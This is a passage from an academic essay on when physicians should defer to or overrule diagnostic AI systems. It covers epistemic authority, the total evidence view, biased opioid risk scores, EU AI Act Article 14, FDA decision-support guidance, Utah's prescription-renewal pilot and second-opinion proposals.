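2. A user who always adopts its verdicts will be right as often as it is.
3. A user who weighs its verdicts against their own reasons will sometimes reject one.
4. Because the authority is the better judge, most of these rejections will be mistakes.
5. Weighing therefore makes the user less accurate than simple adoption.

Suppose an oncologist is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and a system is right about 990. If the diagnostic question has only two possible answers, and the oncologist and the system are never wrong about the same patient, they disagree about 60 patients and the system is right about 50 of them. An oncologist who always insisted on their own verdict would be wrong in five-sixths of the disagreements.

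The weak point is step 4, which holds if an oncologist overrides the system in every disagreement or in a random selection of them. An oncologist may be able to choose better than that. If they override the system for 12 of the 60 patients and are right about 8, the final verdict is correct for 994 patients, which is better than the system alone. If they are right about only 4 of the 12, it is correct for 986, which is worse. The argument therefore depends on whether clinicians can be right in more than half of their overrides, and the system's superior track record does not settle that.

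The total evidence view allows for such selection. Its defenders, including Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, hold that people should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons. The verdict may still get nearly all the weight. If a system is almost always right and the physician has only a vague doubt, the physician should accept the output on both views. The views differ when the physician has a strong reason against the output.

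### Lange's objections to preemption

Lange favours the total evidence view and argues that familiar objections to preemption apply more strongly to machines. One objection is that an authority can miss something a less expert person knows. People usually remember this about human experts, but an opaque system with an excellent record may seem to have taken everything into account already. A physician who has noticed that the man with the chest scan is losing weight might assume the system's output already reflects this, when the system received only the scan.

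Another objection is that preemption can trap people who have learned to trust a bad authority, because it requires them to set aside the reasons that might make them doubt it. Lange thinks the trap is harder to escape with machines, which show no hesitation or self-doubt and increasingly determine what their users see. The second point applies more to news feeds than to a program that reads chest scans. A score can also partly substitute for hesitation, since 0.51 should worry a physician more than 0.99, but only if the system is well calibrated and the software shows the score as well as the box.

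Lange also objects that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A human expert can usually offer reasons to replace the ones a person gives up, but an opaque system gives only its output. A physician who replaces their own reading of the scan with that output would believe that there is a tumour without being able to connect this belief with anything else about the patient. A defender of preemption could answer that the physician can set their reasons aside without forgetting them, and so could accept the output and still remember the blood vessel if a biopsy finds no cancer.

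That answer is less convincing over a whole career. Clinicians who never act on their own readings may lose the ability to make them, and then nobody could catch the system's errors. Lange sees keeping clinicians in practice as an advantage of the total evidence view. However, this gives hospitals a reason to maintain a skill and has no bearing on whether this man has a tumour. If weighing the clinician's reading alongside the output made his diagnosis less accurate, he could reasonably ask the hospital to have clinicians train on practice cases instead.

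### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule that the user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds. The examples in the right-hand column apply each condition to the chest scan.

| Lange's condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated | The developers tested it on scans made with contrast dye, and this scan has none |
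| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The system has boxed the same kind of blood vessel in several healthy patients this month |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | A chest radiologist with a similar record reads the scan as normal |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | A scan from six years ago, which the system never received, shows the same spot at the same size |

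If none of the conditions holds, the user defers. Lange calls this a form of weighing, but in ordinary cases the physician accepts the output just as a preemptionist would. A preemptionist could also accept the conditions about the validated domain and recurring errors, because a system working outside that domain or prone to such errors is not an authority on the question. The two views differ most clearly over evidence the system lacked. Lange wants the physician to include the old scan in the assessment, while strict preemption requires the physician to disregard it.

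The rule applies only to systems that qualify as authorities, and Lange thinks few current ones do. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks of its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Lange considers narrow imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation among the closest to qualifying. Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO on simulated cases are evidence of accuracy, but a clinician would still need the reliability checks and a way to notice those conditions.

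### When the clinician is the one who disagrees

The conditions are easiest to apply when someone other than the user disagrees with the system. Often the only person who disagrees is the physician who has to decide, because nobody else has looked at the scan. The physician's disagreement probably does not count as disagreement from a comparably reliable authority. Lange adopts Jäger's definition, on which a source is an authority for a particular person only if it is in a substantially better position than that person. If the physician is about as reliable as the system, the system is not an authority for them, and Lange's rule does not apply. If the physician is much less reliable, their disagreement does not meet the condition of comparable reliability. Either way, the rule gives no grounds for withholding deference merely because the physician disagrees.

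The physician needs evidence that the system plausibly lacked, such as the six-year-old scan. A different reading of the same evidence, such as the impression that the spot still looks like a blood vessel, is not enough, because the system is assumed to classify such images better than the physician. Some clinical judgement is harder to classify. An experienced physician may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why, and Pozzi and colleagues emphasise how valuable such tacit knowledge can be. If it comes from seeing the patient walk and breathe, a system that received only a scan lacked that evidence.

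Opacity makes it harder to tell what a system considered, but a hospital can still say whether the man's age was among the inputs, even if nobody can say how the system weighed it. If the software listed its inputs beside each output, physicians could quickly see what was missing. To know whether the system is an authority for them at all, they would also need an estimate of their own error rate on similar cases. A hospital can calculate one only if it records what the patients turned out to have and what physicians thought before seeing the output.

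The condition could allow too many overrides. Every patient has features that the system did not receive, so a physician who wants to override an output can nearly always find one. To justify an override, the missing evidence has to change the probability of the diagnosis. An old scan that shows the same spot, unchanged, makes cancer much less likely, whereas knowing that the man is a retired teacher does not.

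The rule also does not tell the physician what to do after withholding deference. Withholding it does not mean that the physician's own diagnosis should prevail. Lange suggests giving the system the missing evidence and asking for a new output, or weighing the physician's reasoning against the output, and refers to a proposal for using second human opinions. The first suggestion works for a language model that accepts written notes, but not for a classifier that accepts only images.

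### Whether a system can be an authority at all

Lange's conditions assume that some systems are authorities. Pozzi and colleagues think the idea of authority is a poor fit for most disagreements in medicine. On Keren's definition, an authority's word replaces further evidence, but physicians usually must consider an output alongside other evidence about the patient. The same problem arises if the clinician is the authority, because the output then has nothing to contribute.

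In one hypothetical case, a 75-year-old patient has sudden breathlessness, a history of bleeding in the gut, and a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A machine-learning system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. The system has drawn on data about many similar patients, while Dr Parker has talked to the patient, who has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. Guidelines do not settle which option is better. Dr Parker might end up recommending a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system proposed at first.

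This example shows that both sides can be partly right about treatment. The example is less helpful for diagnosis, because a clot is either there or not, and a patient's fear of bleeding is not evidence either way. Physicians can still give an output some weight by becoming less certain or ordering another test. Pozzi and colleagues also accept that some outputs can stand alone, as in screening for diabetic eye disease, but they regard these as exceptions.

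Other philosophers deny that a machine can have authority. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) report in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Ferrario and co-authors argued in 2024 that AI tools are not epistemic agents because they lack understanding. Understanding requires the ability to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. This is a good reason not to call a classifier an expert colleague, but it does not show how much weight the classifier's output deserves. A thermometer also lacks understanding, and physicians are right to trust its reading over the feel of a patient's forehead.

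Kerasidou and Kerasidou concede that accurate predictions might be enough for some kind of authority, but they base their own argument on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the methods of medicine. Patients have reason to believe doctors because doctors know how to carry out a good form of inquiry. On this account, medicine tests hypotheses and looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data and cannot check its results against anything outside the data. They conclude that AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice as long as medicine aims to establish why something is so as well as that it is so.

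They anticipate London's point that doctors also use treatments they cannot explain. They reply that medicine treats such gaps as problems to solve, and that the fact that something works is a practical reason to accept it, not a reason to think it true. A reliabilist would reject this last claim for diagnosis, because a diagnostic system "works" when its outputs are mostly true.

The distinction between correlation and cause matters more for some questions than for others. A correlation can be enough to show that a spot is probably a tumour, but not that removing it will help the patient or that the system will still work in a hospital with different patients. Popowicz's account could even support giving some outputs considerable weight. If researchers test a system in randomised trials, as they do with drugs, medicine's own methods give clinicians grounds for believing it.

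### The physician's authority and the patient's trust

Giving weight to the system may also change how patients see their physicians. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that most of the authors it covers argue that physicians will keep their epistemic authority and responsibility even when they delegate tasks to AI. Funer gives a reason to doubt this. If a physician gives up their own view for an opaque output that they cannot connect to the rest of their knowledge, their training adds nothing to the output. Funer concludes that the physician is then no longer an authority on that question and cannot take responsibility for the recommendation.

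A patient can ask a physician for evidence and judge from the answers whether to believe the advice. According to Funer, being able to do this keeps the patient's trust from being blind. Funer also cites later work in which Keren holds that only someone who responds to reasons can give others a reason to set their own evidence aside. If so, Keren's version of preemption does not support deferring to opaque systems. The track-record argument is unaffected, because it requires only that the system be right more often than the clinician.

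The loss of authority that Funer describes is limited to one question. A physician who accepts the box without understanding it still knows what a spot of that size may mean, which tests could confirm it, and what those tests would involve for a man of his age. Funer also argues, in *Accuracy and Interpretability* (2022), that an accurate output is enough for some clinical decisions even if it is opaque, while others require insight into the output because they involve values. An accurate output might settle whether a bone is broken, but not whether to continue treatment that keeps a dying patient alive.

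Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that if physicians have to align with a superior system, patients who used to depend on the physician's judgement will depend on the system's. Patients can rely on a system but cannot trust it as they would a doctor, because it has no goodwill towards them and cannot take on an obligation. Hatherley concludes that relationships of trust in medicine may become shallower.

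Hatherley notes that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment. A patient who holds back a symptom leaves the physician, and perhaps the system, with less evidence.

Hatherley's conclusion depends on the system displacing physicians. If physicians treat it as a tool like a stethoscope, Hatherley expects little effect on trust. In a middle position, the physician usually follows the system but decides when it applies, watches for its errors and explains the result. A patient could trust the physician to do this well, just as patients trust doctors to choose a good laboratory. Whether patients would do so is an empirical question that can't be settled by Hatherley's argument.

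### When a score outweighs the patient's word

Patients are also a source of evidence, and an output can make others less likely to believe them. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, examines the scores that American prescription monitoring programmes use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. One of these, the NarxCare score, wrongly flagged Kathryn because of her pets' prescriptions. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, after staff told her about the high scores in her chart. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference.

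Pozzi describes this as testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for when prejudice leads others to give a person's word less credibility than it deserves. Physicians who doubt a patient for good reasons don't commit this injustice, but Pozzi claims that physicians have come to treat a patient's score as a "marker of trustworthiness". This matters most when the patient's report is the main evidence, as it is for much chronic pain but not for a broken bone, which an X-ray can confirm.

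Pozzi supports the claim with interviews and surveys of clinicians. In work by Leichtling and colleagues, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Physicians also have a personal reason to follow the scores, because the authorities can take legal action against those who prescribe too much. The interviews and surveys concern monitoring data in general and do not show how often a score led a physician to disbelieve a truthful patient.

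Lange's conditions help to explain what went wrong. The score estimates the risk of drug misuse, and nobody had validated it as a test of honesty. Kathryn's account was also the sort of evidence that the system lacked. The physician disbelieved her because of the score, when it could have been a reason to ask her about the prescriptions, and her answer could have corrected it.

Pozzi argues that such errors are also unfairly distributed. Some scores may use criminal history as an indicator, which disadvantages racial minorities because police in the United States watch them more closely. The company behind NarxCare does not disclose how it weighs the indicators, so neither patients nor physicians can easily challenge a result.

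In the commentary *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns replies that almost the same criticisms apply to people. Physicians disbelieved women and members of minorities long before they had risk scores, and nobody can inspect a physician's biases on a given day. Burns thinks a rigorous system could help correct these biases. Burns calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully and accurately as they could reasonably expect to question a person doing the same task, and admits the current opioid programmes may not meet this standard.

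Pozzi's response, *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), addresses the objection that her argument idealises ordinary medicine and that the injustice is much the same when only people are involved. It also addresses the complaint that she neglects automation bias, which some consider the core of the problem. Her original article already mentions automation bias as one reason physicians overestimate the scores. It also notes that a colleague without the prejudice can, at least in principle, correct a prejudiced physician, whereas a faulty score can influence every physician and pharmacist who looks the patient up.

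That difference gives faulty scores a wider reach, but it does not refute Burns, who defends systems that let people check what produced a score. With such a system, Kathryn's physician could have looked up which prescriptions had raised her score, and would have found the animals' medicines among them.

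## Laws and guidelines that give the clinician the last word

Most rules on medical AI require only that a human be able to overrule an output, and do not specify how much weight clinicians should give it. Pozzi and colleagues call this the overruling approach. Under such a rule, the physician who sees a blood vessel where the CT system has drawn a box may report the scan as normal, and the software must not prevent this.

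### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the most detailed legal version of this rule. Its current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be free to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation.

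Article 14 requires that a system allow a physician to overrule it, but does not tell the physician to do so. Software that only draws a box on a scan meets this requirement easily, because the physician can ignore the box. The requirement matters more when software acts on its own outputs, for example by removing scans it classifies as normal from a radiologist's worklist. The hospital would then need a way to put a scan back.

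The same article has a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, a check the law does not require for a suspected tumour. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border control.

A diagnostic system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI. But Article 14 does not apply to them yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the date for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August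 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming device law so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act. The European Parliament planned to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). A hospital that buys a diagnostic system today therefore cannot be sure that Article 14 of the Act will ever fully apply to that system.

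### International and professional guidance

Several guidelines without the force of law take the same position, and Pozzi and colleagues quote the relevant passages. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance bases it on human autonomy, stating that clinicians should be able to override a system's decisions and that people should be able to restrict the machine's autonomy and make it "intrinsically reversible". The American Medical Association's 2024 principles call for "specified qualified human intervention points", so someone has to decide in advance where in the process a qualified person steps in. FUTURE-AI, a 2025 guideline for trustworthy medical AI, recommends that people check for biases, errors and implausible explanations, and overrule predictions "when necessary".

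The Montreal Declaration of 2018 reserves final decisions that affect a person's life or quality of life for human beings, but only "where time and circumstance permit". This wording might allow a machine to make the decision in an emergency. American regulators instead treat urgency as a reason to supervise the software more closely.

### The American test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some programs in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. In guidance dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) sets out the four criteria that an exempt program must meet:

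1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

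The CT system fails the first criterion, so it remains a device even if its explanations are good. A language model that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms and laboratory values could be exempt.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language the software's intended patients, inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results. The software should also alert the professional to missing or corrupted patient data. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may choose another approach. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a post on FDA Law Blog, called the disclosures that the FDA seemed to demand in 2022 "virtually impossible to meet". It was unclear how a company could tell clinicians enough without revealing trade secrets.

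It is unclear whether an opaque model can meet the criterion. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. Developers of an opaque model could supply most of what the FDA recommends, because it is evidence about the system in general, much like Durán's reliability indicators. But such evidence gives a physician a reason to rely on the output, and the criterion is meant to make that reliance unnecessary. The FDA adds that it helps professionals to see how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline, but an opaque model cannot show them this.

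A diagnostic model has a better case for avoiding device regulation when a physician can check its answer without knowing how the model reached it. If a language model suggests adrenal insufficiency for a patient with fatigue, low blood pressure and low sodium, the physician can look up the disease and compare its signs with the patient's. The physician can't check a bare risk score this way, especially if it depends on hundreds of variables that nobody can connect with the disease. The FDA expects recommendations to use information that the professional can understand. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also used genetic data of no established relevance, the FDA would regulate it.

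The FDA would also regulate the program if it predicted a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. The agency considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

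Software that fails the test can still be sold if it meets the requirements for devices, which may include getting FDA clearance or approval first. The regulator then examines evidence about the system because clinicians may be unable to examine the basis for its output. The physician still can't tell from that review whether the box on this man's scan is right.

### Utah's staged review

Utah has a rule that specifies how an AI's prescription renewals must be reviewed. In a state-approved pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions and sends them directly to the patient's pharmacy. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may prescribe on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

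The physician has the last word only in the first stage. Later, the physician may notice a mistake only after the patient has started using a cream, and can then correct the decision but not prevent it. This seems acceptable for a cream that the patient can stop using, but it would not be for an operation.

The first stage, at 250 renewals per drug class, is also too small to reliably reveal rare errors. If the physician found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A mistake that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not occurring in the first 250. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error, which is doubtful if the physician sees the AI's choice first.

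Counting by drug class is a sensible precaution, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how the system will perform with antidepressants. According to the law firm Dinsmore, the main legal concern is that the system makes clinical judgements reserved for licensed professionals.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar pilot agreement as a 12-month test that will provide data before the state permanently changes its law, and stresses that the agreement is not an endorsement.

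### Knowing when to overrule

The main objection to the overruling approach is that it does not specify when clinicians should overrule a system. Pozzi and colleagues, who also criticise deference and second opinions, argue that phrases such as "when necessary" leave this to the user. A clinician who dislikes algorithms might therefore reject the outputs of a reliable system.

Rules that give the clinician the last word allow it to be used well or badly. In the earlier example, an oncologist and a system disagreed about 60 of 1,000 patients. If the oncologist overrules the system for only the 10 patients about whom it is wrong, the final verdict is correct for all 1,000. If the oncologist overrules it for only the 50 about whom it is right, the final verdict is correct for 940, fewer than either would have achieved alone.

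Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where a human overruled a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They acknowledge that they have no comparable medical case and that researchers have largely neglected the harm from overruling correct outputs. Such harm is easy to overlook because, if a physician dismisses a box that correctly marks a tumour, the patient's file may later show only a missed tumour unless someone checks what the system had found.

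The usual reply is that the rules are about responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea of meaningful human control in the debate about autonomous weapons. They hold that humans should ultimately remain in control of important decisions, and therefore morally responsible for them. In medicine, this means the patient can ask someone to justify the diagnosis. It would also be unfair to blame physicians for decisions they had no power to change. Pozzi and colleagues add that patients may accept AI more readily when a human can overrule it.

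Under one version of meaningful human control, people should override a system when it fails to reflect the moral reasons of those affected by its decisions. A physician could use this principle to reject a recommended treatment that the patient does not want, but it is little help in deciding whether a spot is a tumour.

Clinicians need the power to overrule a system because they are responsible for the diagnosis, but they may not be able to use that power well. A physician with thirty seconds per scan and no way to trace the output may have to answer for errors that they had little chance of catching. Experiments are needed to show how often clinicians do catch them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions as well as being able to intervene. Ben Green,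 who studies how governments use algorithms, would move the burden away from individuals altogether. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, his proposal would require institutions to justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review.

### Matching the check to the output

*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) also gives institutions more of the work. Under its Epistemic Authority–Trust–Responsibility framework, a committee assigns a language model to one of four tiers, based on the kind of output it will produce, before a hospital uses it.

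| Tier | Example | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft or summary | A referral letter compiled from the patient's record | A clinician reviews it before sending it |
| 2. Reminder | A note that a patient on long-term steroids has had no bone density scan | A traceable source, and a log of whether the clinician acted on it |
| 3. Hypothesis or suggestion | Possible diagnoses for an unexplained lung disease | Independent clinical validation, and a written reason for accepting or rejecting the suggestion |
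| 4. Evidence claim | A statement that two drugs are unsafe together | A citation to primary evidence, and a formal audit by the institution |

If a drafting tool begins to suggest diagnoses, the rules of the higher tier apply to the whole interaction. Most diagnostic outputs would belong to Tier 3, where clinicians have to give a reason even when they agree with the system. This requirement goes further than a power to overrule, which clinicians don't use when they make the same mistake as the system. A hospital could also compare the written reasons with what patients turned out to have, and learn which reasons for overruling the system tend to be good ones.

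The paper uses the term "epistemic placebo" for an oversight measure that creates a documented appearance of compliance but lacks at least one of four things: a reviewer competent in the field, a defined process with decision points, enforceable consequences for noncompliance, and a record that an auditor can examine. A hospital policy stating that "a physician oversees all AI outputs" would be a placebo if it named no reviewer and nobody recorded the decisions. An incomplete arrangement does not count as one if the hospital has documented the gaps and set a deadline for closing them. Utah's rule for Doctronic provides at least a defined process and, in the first stage, a physician as reviewer. A hospital could still use software that satisfies Article 14 without anyone checking its outputs.

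The framework also divides responsibility before anything goes wrong. Developers are responsible for validating and updating the model. Hospitals are responsible for classifying its outputs, ensuring that someone verifies them, detecting harm and keeping records. Clinicians do the daily checking, and outside auditors examine the records. In the paper's example, a junior clinician accepts a drug interaction alert without verifying it and wrongly changes a patient's medication. Under the framework, this is a failure of the hospital's governance as well as an individual error. That is fairer to clinicians than a rule that gives them the last word but leaves them to work out the checks themselves.

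The proposal is harder to apply where staff are scarce. The paper advises small clinics to use only Tiers 1 and 2 unless they have outside support, and to log each output as reviewed or not reviewed. Yet it tells auditors to suspect a placebo when the records do not show whether reviewers accepted, rejected or changed an output. A small clinic that followed the advice could fail this test.

Nobody has yet tested whether the framework protects patients. One of the paper's hypotheses is that labels such as "EU AI Act compliant" make clinicians trust a system more and rely on it too much when it is wrong. The proposed experiment would give clinicians outputs containing planted misinformation, some labelled "certified" and others "uncertified", and measure the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and confidence. If the labels did not increase over-reliance, the idea of an epistemic placebo would be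 "empirically empty" by the paper's own standard.

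## Proposals for a second physician, a peer panel or a soundboard

A clinician who makes the final decision may still have nobody to discuss the case with, so several philosophers propose involving other people. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Kempt and Nagel would require a physician to consult a colleague whenever a system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's own. Others would have a group of doctors discuss the output, or base the response on what the disagreement is about.

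### Three types of second opinion

Kempt and Nagel sort second opinions by who or what initiates them. A patient may ask for one, often because they doubt the first diagnosis. A physician may ask for one, usually informally, when they are unsure or a colleague knows more about the problem. The type of case may also require one. In Germany's breast screening programme, for example, a second expert automatically checks the first physician's diagnosis, and for some cancers physicians from different specialties discuss the patient at a conference.

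The same duties apply in all three arrangements. Whoever asks must pass on all the evidence, including anything that might lead to an unwelcome answer, and whoever answers must take as much care as if theirs were the first diagnosis. The second physician may agree, reach a different diagnosis, or conclude that there is too little evidence for any diagnosis, which a classifier trained only on the labels "normal", "nodule" and "pneumonia" cannot do.

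### Why a system is not a peer

Two physicians who disagree about the man's chest scan can ask each other for reasons. One might change the other's mind by pointing out that the spot continues as a vessel on the next image, or they might find that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel treat such a dispute as a peer disagreement, in which both opinions initially deserve equal weight. The physician in charge may still reject the colleague's diagnosis but has to justify doing so.

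A system cannot take part in this exchange, because it neither gives reasons nor responds to them. The physician could change the system's settings until the output looked sensible, but the system would then no longer be a check on the physician. In Kempt and Nagel's view, explanation programs such as LIME help only a little. The features these programs list are close to reasons, but physicians have to add their own assumptions to turn them into a medical argument, whereas a colleague would make the argument for them.

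Kempt and Nagel conclude that the burden of proof shifts to the physician. The physician should not ignore the output, since its purpose is to check their work, but they also cannot show where it went wrong. They cannot fully explain a decision to reject the output, and if they accept it, they have to answer for a diagnosis whose basis they do not know.

Matthias Braun and co-authors, whose objection the article discusses, deny that the burden shifts. Most diagnoses are uncertain, and on their view an output is one more piece of evidence for the physician to weigh. Kempt and Nagel answer that, by this reasoning, a colleague's opinion would also be only evidence, yet physicians treat it as a rival diagnosis of equal standing. This shows that a colleague's opinion differs from a test result, but not that an output is more like the opinion than the test result. A physician who gets a surprising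 blood result can repeat the test or look for another cause without having to prove the laboratory wrong. Physicians could treat an output with a known error rate in the same way.

### The rule of disagreement

The rule of disagreement applies when an autonomous diagnostic system's diagnosis "contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician-in-charge". Kempt and Nagel count this as a "disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the system confirms the first diagnosis with enough confidence, the physician can proceed alone. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel's short summary of their proposal, calls the other physician's view a third opinion that breaks the tie.

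The physician would ask a colleague to read the chest scan. If the colleague also sees a vessel, two people can explain why the scan is normal. If the colleague sees a nodule, the two physicians can debate the finding.

The rule is mainly meant to ensure that someone can answer for the diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician whose colleague gives a different diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They hold that the physician may not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The example is less convincing than they suggest, because most patients would want their physician to take a dead expert's report seriously, and the physician could take responsibility for following it. The physician can no longer ask the colleague questions, but that matters mostly if the report is hard to understand.

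Clear responsibility does not guarantee an accurate diagnosis. Two physicians with similar training may both miss a faint tumour that the system detected, and under the rule they would override a correct output. How many errors the rule prevents depends partly on how often the second physician repeats the first one's mistakes.

Many physicians say they would want another opinion when a physician and a system disagree. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* reports a survey that asked what to do if the two were equally accurate. Of the 162 physicians who answered, 53% would request a third opinion, 44% would favour the physician, and only one would favour the system. When the system was assumed to be more accurate, 68% would request a third opinion and 11% would favour the system. The cases were hypothetical, and a busy physician might act differently.

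Kempt and Nagel write in their introduction that a colleague is needed when the output deviates "too far" from the first diagnosis, but they do not define how far is too far. If the physician's diagnosis is third on a language model's ranked list, it is unclear whether the list contradicts it. The rule also does not specify whether the colleague should see the output. A colleague who sees a box the system has drawn on an image may examine that spot more carefully, but may also be swayed by it. One who does not see it gives a more independent opinion but cannot say whether the system found something that both physicians missed.

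Even a colleague who sees the output cannot question the system. Funer compares an output that contradicts the conventional diagnosis, and that nobody can check, to the philosophical problem of a novice who has to choose between two experts. The second physician is experienced at reading scans and can judge the first physician's reasons, but knows no more than the first physician about why the system drew the box.

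### Committing to a diagnosis first

Kempt and Nagel want physicians to make a diagnosis before they see the system's output. Physicians must be able to justify their diagnoses, and the system does not supply reasons they could use. Without an independent diagnosis, there would also be nothing for the output to contradict. They compare physicians who rely too much on the system to drivers who let a car's autopilot do things it was not certified to do. Making the first diagnosis also keeps physicians in practice.

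However, the rule gives physicians a motive to look at the output first, because they have to find a colleague only if they disagree with it. Kempt and Nagel foresee that physicians might "reverse-engineer" a diagnosis to match the output. Besides appealing to professional ethics, they suggest a merely reactive system, which would respond only after the physician had proposed a diagnosis. Software can enforce that order, but a physician can still enter "normal" after a quick glance.

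Disagreeing with the system may also reduce physicians' standing. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, worry that physicians will become reluctant to propose rare diseases if others can compare their diagnoses with the system's. Physicians may also feel pressure to "let the machine go first" and adjust their own diagnoses to avoid a conflict. In either case, the patient loses the independent opinion that the system was supposed to check.

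Suppose the physician enters "normal", sees the box, looks again and recognises a nodule. As worded, the rule still seems to require a colleague's review, because the output contradicted the initial diagnosis. That looks unnecessary when the physician can now see what they missed. But if the rule exempted physicians who change their minds, they could avoid review by deferring to the system.

The system also has to process cases in which the physician feels sure. Otherwise, a clinician who is confident and wrong would never learn that the system's diagnosis was different. In the interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers on the Use of AI Tools*, some highly experienced clinicians said they consulted a melanoma-detection system when they were still unsure after using their own judgement. One melanographer, a specialist in imaging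 skin lesions, used it only in such cases.

Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some benefits of automation. A system that analyses a scan in seconds saves less time if a physician has to diagnose the patient first. They think that where there are no doctors, the need for medical care outweighs the concern about responsibility, so a system that laypeople can use would be acceptable. A clinic with only one doctor is a harder case, because that doctor can make the first diagnosis but may have nobody to consult.

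### Agreement and false confirmation

According to Kempt and Nagel, a physician whose diagnosis is confirmed has no reason to suspect an error. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that physicians must also justify relying on agreement. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis by different routes or by coincidence. Only their reasons show whether the two opinions support each other, and an opaque system gives no reasons.

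If nobody can question the system when it contradicts the physician, the same is true when it confirms the diagnosis, so Jongsma and Sand infer that the rule should require another physician in both cases. The hospital would then need two physicians as well as the system for every patient, which would add work instead of saving it. Jongsma and Sand see this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

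One can defend treating agreement and disagreement differently without assuming that agreement is infallible. If the physician and the system are both usually right and tend to make different mistakes, their agreement makes the diagnosis more probable, even if nobody knows the system's reasons. When their diagnoses are incompatible, at least one is wrong, so a hospital with too few physicians has good reason to use their time on those cases. But the hospital would need evidence that the physician and the system do tend to make different mistakes. If the system has learned radiologists' shared mistakes from their labels, its agreement with a radiologist is much weaker evidence than it seems.

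Pozzi and colleagues, who include Jongsma and Sand, return to this problem and call it "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues. A false confirmation occurs when the clinician and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis. The rule of disagreement does not catch it because there is no disagreement to trigger a review. The clinician may also become more confident in the wrong diagnosis and stop looking for alternatives.

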